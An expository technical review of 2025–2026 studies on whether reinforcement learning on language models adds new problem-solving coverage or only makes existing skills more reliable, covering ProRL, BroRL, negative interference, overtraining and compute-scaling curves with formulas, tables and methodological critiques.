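*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one way training could enable a model to solve problems that the starting model almost never solves. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. Raising the success rate of each step to 70 percent increases that chance to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The model can learn the steps from easier problems, without ever being rewarded for solving the difficult one.

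One study tested whether trained models stay within what the starting model can solve, using four invented algebraic systems, including one based on knitting instructions and another on a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6 percent at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on the problems it solved was about 60 percent.

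These results show that training on easy problems can greatly improve performance on harder ones. But 128 failures don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve a problem. In the five-step example, a model with a success rate of 0.24 percent would have a 73 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts. With several thousand samples, the starting models might have solved many of the problems that the study counts as new.

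The gains may also have come from the models first learning the rules of the systems or the required answer format, since average reward on the single-operation problems began near zero and rose sharply. But the explanation based on more reliable steps has some support, because when Wang, Li and colleagues multiplied a model's separately measured accuracies on each step, the product had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.96 with its accuracy on the whole problem.

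The argument is more persuasive for longer problems. On a 20-step problem, a model with a 30 percent success rate per step would produce about one correct solution in 29 billion attempts. At 70 percent per step, it would solve the problem about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90 percent about once in 8. No realistic number of samples would reveal the ability of the model at 30 percent, even though training had only made its existing skills more reliable. Late improvements in a long run could therefore matter a lot. Raising the success rate per step from 70 to 90 percent would make a correct answer only about 1.3 times as likely on a one-step problem, but about 150 times as likely on the 20-step problem.

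Real reasoning doesn't follow this formula exactly, because steps aren't independent and a model may correct an earlier error. Training can also make some steps less reliable. In the same experiments, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had done well before, while Qwen models mostly didn't.

### How learning one problem can harm another

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied these harmful side effects, which they call negative interference. For a small update based on answer y to problem x, the change in the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

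Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × K × A

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the first answer, and K measures how well the gradients of the two answers align. Reinforcing the first answer makes the second more probable if K is positive and less probable if K is negative, even when both answers are correct.

One study collected four answers from the starting model to each of a set of training problems and tracked their probabilities during a GRPO run. The correct answers became steadily less probable. Average pass@256 on four mathematics benchmarks fell below the starting model's level after about 300 steps and continued to decline. Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO reduced coverage in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025, from 48 to 25 percent.

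The measurements probably overstate the harm, because they track the probability of particular solutions. If a model starts to solve a problem in a different way, its old solutions become less probable even if its success rate improves. Nguyen and colleagues do report a strong correlation between interference and falling coverage across pairs of checkpoints, but both tend to change in one direction during a run, so some correlation would be likely even if neither caused the other.

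Reinforcement learning on one set of problems can reduce coverage on another, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math. The model sometimes reasons in ordinary language and sometimes by writing code. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so reinforcement learning made it more common. On the Minerva benchmark, code had worked better at first, and coverage fell as the model stopped using it. The training reward did not encourage the model to keep using code for problems where it worked better.

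Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on the model's own answers reinforces this tendency. Common solutions appear in more samples and receive more reward, so they become more probable and rare solutions become even harder to find. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it restrains changes only on the answers in the current batch. In their test, changes beyond the clipping range became more frequent on other problems, while their frequency within the batch stayed stable.

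To reduce interference, they then developed a modified training method, SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and adds a penalty for forgetting answers that the starting model would give. The table shows pass@k at large k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
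| MATH500 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Minerva | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |

Across the three models, SELF had higher coverage than the starting model in 9 of the 12 cases, and its single-attempt accuracy was close to GRPO's. Loss of coverage therefore seems to depend on the choice of problems and penalties, rather than being an unavoidable result of rewarding correct answers. Some of the gains could still be lucky guesses, because SELF also keeps the model's answers more varied.

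### A longer run without a loss of coverage

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked coverage for longer. They tested 13 public checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, from step 200 to step 2,600 of its reinforcement learning, on GSM8K. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent.

The run shows that coverage doesn't have to fall over thousands of steps, but it is weak evidence that coverage grows. The pass@256 test appears to have used only 128 problems, so the increase amounts to about three problems. The first checkpoint had already had 200 steps of training, so the comparison would miss any loss before then. Because accuracy improved so little, the model may not have changed enough to lose much coverage.

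Bangera and Gupta also looked for changes inside the model. They inserted an arithmetic error into an early step of a correct solution, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and let the model finish. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the error from the model's internal activations. The probe's score for arithmetic errors stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for two other types of error were similarly flat.

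To check the method, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. The probes scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but close to chance on those at the intermediate steps. They conclude that reinforcement learning changed which answers the model gives but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

The title overstates what the experiment shows. A stable error signal means that the information was equally available throughout training, but the model could still have learned to use it better. The probes also covered only simple arithmetic errors, so they would miss a new strategy for solving a problem. GSM8K is poorly suited to finding new strategies because the model could already solve nearly all of the test problems within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested a model from the same OLMo series on six mathematics benchmarks, most of them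 much harder, and compared it with its actual starting model. The trained model solved 83 problems that the starting model did not, but failed on 104 that the starting model had solved, a difference that could be due to chance.

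## Long training runs that report new reasoning abilities

Nvidia's ProRL project aimed to show that longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems. The title of the original paper, from May 2025, says that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". The trained model improved a great deal in five domains, but it is much less clear that it can solve problems its starting model could not, partly because the starting model often lost marks on puzzles for putting its answers in the wrong format.

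### How Nvidia kept the run going

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, describes the method in detail. Training began from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model. In each round, the model generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the optimizer made four updates. The run took roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs, or about 16,000 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues report that ProRL's training run lasted about 2,000 steps, while Zhu and colleagues report more than 3,000. If the lower figure counts rounds, the run made about 8,000 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000002. By the earlier rounding calculation, random updates of that size and number would change about 73 percent of stored weights with values near 0.02. That is not far from the 62 percent of all weights that changed in ProRL's model.

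Long runs often stall because of entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become so alike that GRPO can no longer improve the model. Nvidia took several measures to keep the answers varied.

Nvidia used decoupled clipping, which sets separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. It raised the upper limit from the usual 20 percent to 40 percent and left the lower one at 20. A token with a probability of 1 percent can then reach about 1.4 percent in a round before the incentive to raise it further disappears, compared with 1.2 percent under the usual limit. Over ten rounds, it can reach about 29 percent instead of about 6 percent, so useful but rare tokens can become common much faster.

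Nvidia also used dynamic sampling, a method from *DAPO* that discards problems whose answers all get the same score. It sampled answers at a high temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens appear more often. In a comparison early in training, a temperature of 0.6 led to falling rewards and lower accuracy on AIME 2024.

Unlike *DAPO*, Nvidia kept a small KL penalty. Its researchers argue that dropping the penalty makes sense for a purely pretrained model, because it has to change its behaviour a lot to reason well, but that a distilled model benefits from staying close to what it already does.

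In a long run, however, the penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model. It can eventually outweigh the reward, so the updates have less and less effect. Nvidia therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, which brought the penalty back to zero. DeepSeek had done this on a fixed schedule, but Nvidia did it when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and restarted the optimizer at the same time.

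When the researchers extended the first stage of training, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Resetting the reference model and the optimizer allowed it to improve again. They don't report resetting the two separately, so the benefit could come from removing the penalty, clearing the optimizer's running averages, or both.

ProRL consisted of eight consecutive runs, and the settings changed along the way:

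| Run | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four domains, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens | improvement, then instability |
| 2 | reset | further improvement |
| 3 | instruction-following tasks added | answers that repeated themselves and didn't end |
| 4 and 5 | penalty for answers that don't end properly | shorter answers, then a plateau |
| 6 and 7 | 32 answers per problem, two resets | longer answers and higher scores |
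| 8 | 16,000-token context limit, 16 answers per problem | small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model's improvement can't be credited to training length alone, because the tasks, rewards, number of answers and context limit also changed. Nvidia guided these changes with a validation set that included parts of the benchmarks it later reported, such as AIME 2024 and the science test GPQA Diamond. This may have raised the final scores slightly.

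### What improved, and by how much

The next table shows the average gains over the starting model. Gains in mathematics, code and science are measured in percentage points of pass@1. Gains in puzzles and instruction following are measured in points of average score on a 100-point scale, because the checkers for those tasks can give partial credit.

| Domain | Training problems | Gain | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
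| Mathematics | 40,000 | 14.7 | pass@1 |
| Code | 24,000 | 13.9 | pass@1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | 54.8 | average score |
| Science | 25,000 | 25.1 | pass@1 |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | 18.1 | average score |

(The results section of *Scaling Up RL* gives slightly different figures for three domains: 15.7 for mathematics, 25.9 for science and 22.0 for instruction following.)

The gain on logic puzzles is by far the largest, but also the hardest to interpret. The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate problems, and the instructions ask for the answer between specific tags. The starting model usually put its answer in a box instead, as it had learned to do in mathematics, so it scored badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic. The trained model did very well on these easy tasks, and the researchers conclude that the format was fairly easy to learn.

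The model often made no meaningful progress on harder kinds of puzzle, including some games and visual pattern problems. The researchers attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggest adding more fine-tuning data. If long training were building new skills from scratch, one would hope to see progress on these puzzles.

Regrading the starting model's puzzle answers with either format accepted would show how much of the 54.8 points came from formatting. The result would probably vary a lot between the 96 puzzle types.

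### Whether ProRL's coverage grew

None of these gains shows whether coverage grew, and *Scaling Up RL* doesn't report pass@k for larger k. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, ProRL-v2, the project's second version, lost far more problems than it gained. Two of the researchers who made that comparison also contributed to Nvidia's report, so the result is unlikely to come from hostility to the project.

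ProRL-v2 could still have gained coverage on particular kinds of task, most likely puzzles, since the starting model had little training on them. But puzzles are also where formatting could distort the measurement most. If the starting model can solve a puzzle but uses the required tags in only 1 answer in 1,000, it would get credit at most 12 percent of the time with 128 attempts. Training that taught it only to use the tags could raise pass@128 to nearly 100 percent, which would look like a new ability.

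The starting model also complicates the comparison, because DeepSeek had already distilled reasoning methods into it from a much stronger model, possibly including some that it rarely used. Reinforcement learning could lead the model to use those methods often without discovering any new ones, though the same could be true of skills learned in pretraining.

ProRL also can't separate the effect of training longer from the effect of training on more domains. A model trained on five domains should improve in more of them than one trained only on mathematics, even in a run of the same length. A fair test would include a short and a long run on mathematics alone and a short and a long run on all five domains, with the same settings otherwise. If only the long run on all five domains gained coverage, both longer training and more domains would be necessary.

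### Taking more samples instead of more steps

ProRL-v2 trained for 3,000 steps and then reached a plateau. Its main algorithmic change was to normalise advantages over the whole batch instead of within the group, though it still subtracts the group's average first. This gives rare successes less extra influence. The only correct answer in a group of 16 counts 1.25 times as much as each correct answer does when four of the 16 are correct, compared with 2.2 times under GRPO.

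Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried to get past the plateau by drawing 512 answers per problem instead of 16. Their reasoning starts from a single choice among many options, some correct and some not. After one update, the total probability of the correct options changes by

ΔQ₊ = (η/N) × [(R₊ − S) Q₋ A + (S − R₋) Q₊ B + S (Q₊ U₋ − Q₋ U₊)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- η is the learning rate and N is the number of samples.
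- Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of the correct and incorrect options.
- R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and incorrect samples.
- S is the sum of the sampled options' probabilities, each multiplied by its reward.
- A and B are the sums of squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled incorrect options.
- U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the correct and incorrect options that no sample contained.

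The first two terms can't be negative, because rewarding sampled successes and penalising sampled failures both help. The third can be negative. If S is positive, the update lowers the scores of all unsampled options, which does harm when the correct ones are more concentrated than the incorrect ones.

Drawing more samples shrinks that last term. If an option has a probability of 1 percent, 16 samples have an 85 percent chance of missing it, but 512 samples have only a 0.6 percent chance. In a simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct, some correct options lost probability when the number of samples was small, but none did when it was very large.

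A real answer involves thousands of such choices, and one set of weights controls them all. A solution with a one-in-a-million probability will almost certainly be missing even from 512 samples. The formula therefore gives good reason to expect less accidental damage from larger samples, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model's coverage will grow.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues continued training the ProRL-v2 model in both ways, after doubling its context limit to 16,384 tokens:

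| Answers per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 0 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 answers per problem, the model improved more in less time. Generating this many answers to the same problem also used the hardware more efficiently, roughly doubling the number of answers generated per second. Dynamic sampling kept 62 percent of the answers, up from 41 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain both successes and failures.

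The experiment suggests that the plateau was partly a result of ProRL's settings, but the gains over the model at the plateau were small, at 1.3 to 2.2 points. In a separate comparison on more than 10,000 problem instances after equal computation, the advantage in pass@1 was a third of a percentage point. The researchers also raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If they measured batch size in answers, the rate was about 2.8 times as high as in the run with 16 answers, so the number of samples may not explain the whole gain.

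These scores measure average performance, so they are weak evidence of whether the model gained coverage. BroRL extends ProRL but isn't an independent replication, because it comes largely from the same Nvidia researchers and starts from their model.

### Problems that enter and leave coverage

Total coverage can fall even when a model learns to solve some new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems by tracking individual ones through a run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 140 steps, or 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems.

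Most of the benefit came in the first five passes. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Their explanation is that most updates go to problems that can no longer add to coverage. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

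For pass@256, this rate is about 198 when p is 0.1 percent, about 20 when p is 1 percent, and almost zero when p is 12.5 percent. Further training on a problem the model already solves 12.5 percent of the time can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably increase coverage. It can still reduce coverage on other problems by making the model's answers less varied. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

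They then tested the models on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. The starting model failed 265 of them. After training, the model solved 38 of those 265 but failed 152 that the starting model had solved.

Some of these changes are due to luck, so the researchers calculated how likely each would be if the model's success rate had stayed the same. Suppose a problem has no correct answers in one set of 256 and c correct answers in another. If the true rate is the same in both, the chance that all c successes fall in the second set is

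C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50 percent for one success but about 3 percent for five. Of the 38 new problems, 3 had at least five correct answers, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training.

The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for gains. The model answered one of the new problems correctly at least ten times, which would happen by luck in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases, so it probably improved on that problem. The study shows that a falling total can hide real improvements, but 256 failures don't prove that the starting model was unable to solve these problems.

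### Learning from problems with no correct answers

Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on the two harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines.

A model trained with standard GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but this experiment counted each wrong answer as −1 even when the whole group was wrong. Training makes the sampled wrong answers less probable, and the probability they lose has to go to other answers, including correct ones.

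Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60 percent of the time, other wrong answers 39.9 percent of the time and the correct answer 0.1 percent of the time. If training reduces the most common wrong answer to 50 percent and the other answers grow in proportion, the correct answer rises to 0.125 percent. This small improvement raises pass@256 from about 23 to 27 percent, and further rounds of training can add to it.

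The model could probably already solve many of the problems. A problem with a pass@256 of 99 percent has a success rate of about 1.8 percent per attempt, so eight attempts will all fail 87 percent of the time. A model that fails a problem eight times may therefore still be able to solve it.

The experiment never rewarded a correct answer, because each update left out any problem that had one in its group of attempts, so the gain in coverage is unlikely to come from the model discovering a new method and practising it. Suppressing common mistakes makes a model try a wider range of answers, which can uncover correct reasoning but can also produce more lucky guesses.

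The researchers developed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) for practical use. It gives the most weight to problems the model never solves in eight attempts, less to those it solves one to three times, and none to the rest. The table compares pass@256 for BBG and REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO.

| Benchmark | Starting model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
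| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG prevented the loss of coverage while raising pass@1 on all four benchmarks. Coverage increased substantially only on AIME 2025, where 10 points amount to three problems. Each result comes from a single training run. The results are better evidence that coverage losses are avoidable than that reinforcement learning adds much coverage.

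### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave their models help with problems they could not solve. Their method has three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to every training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it can solve, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
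3. Train it with GRPO on a range of problems that is difficult but still includes enough that it sometimes solves.

The fine-tuning is meant to give GRPO some correct answers to reinforce. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct one rises from 1.6 to 15 percent.

The evaluation covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed 538 problems in total. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that they had previously solved.

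Pass@1 and pass@256 often both improved. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most on MATH500, where its pass@256 rose from 73.6 to 88.0 percent with the curriculum but fell to 55.4 percent with ordinary RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR had higher coverage than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

The controls don't show which part of the method was responsible. Across the three rounds, each model learned from 60 to 103 solutions written by a stronger model, and distillation can increase coverage without any reinforcement learning. The study compares the curriculum only with the starting models and ordinary RLVR. Isolating the cause would also require a model trained on the teacher's solutions without GRPO, and another trained on them before ordinary RLVR.

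Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3 percent of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, although Wei and colleagues measured 73.9 percent on MATH for its pretrained version. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning solved 15.2 percent. The answers may have been cut off before they were finished (Cai, Fang and colleagues don't state the length limit), or the checker may have rejected their format. If either problem affected the starting models, training could have increased coverage by teaching them to finish sooner or to use the accepted format.

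Some of the results are also inconsistent. The main table gives Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9 percent on MATH500 after the curriculum, while the appendix gives 46.1 percent and lists 63.9 as its pass@2. Both give its coverage on that test as 95.9 percent.

### How returns level off with compute

Khatri and colleagues studied much larger runs, including one 3.5 times as long as ProRL in reported steps. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the training compute C increases:

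R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises, and was about 2 for the paper's recommended recipe, ScaleRL, in one set of experiments.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, closely matched the results up to 100,000. For the larger Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000.

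The ceiling depends on the training setup as well as the starting model. In one comparison, using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised it, while choices such as how to normalise the advantages mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. A model that stops improving under one setup may therefore improve further under a better one.

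However, these curves show the average success rate over 16 attempts per problem on 1,000 held-out problems from the training collection, so they don't measure coverage.

Researchers in 2026 questioned how early anyone can find the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute brings the same gain. Both fit the observed training almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute for mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning.

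The table shows why the two laws are hard to tell apart. It lists the share of the total possible gain under an S-shaped curve with B = 2, next to a straight-line forecast from the curve's first three points.

| Compute relative to C_mid | S-shaped curve | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 94% | 110% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 140% |

A run that stopped at the third row would not show that returns were about to diminish. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run reaches saturation. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the plateau, treating it as a fixed point of training, where the model stops changing.

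### Why frontier models don't settle the question

Closed models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI have improved while their developers greatly increased reinforcement learning compute, so it seems unlikely that reinforcement learning stops helping after a few hundred steps. But other things also changed between versions, so these improvements don't show that the extra training taught the models to solve problems their starting models could not.

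*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, is a good predictor of its accuracy after reinforcement learning. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Someone who knew only the two models' scores and dates could easily have credited reinforcement learning for an advantage that came from the starting model.

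Developers may also add better training data, including worked solutions from stronger models, which can increase coverage through distillation. Tools make the comparison even harder, since a model that can run code may avoid an arithmetic mistake and solve a problem it would otherwise fail, even if its reasoning hasn't improved. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a higher benchmark score may mean a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the same ceiling, or a change in how the test measures performance.

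The number of attempts can have an especially large effect on how capable a system appears. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a system that makes 100 attempts and uses a reliable checker to pick out a correct one will solve it about 63 percent of the time. Users see a single answer, so they can't tell whether the model has learned something new or has had more attempts. To separate these effects, a company would have to test its model before and after reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools, answer length and number of attempts.
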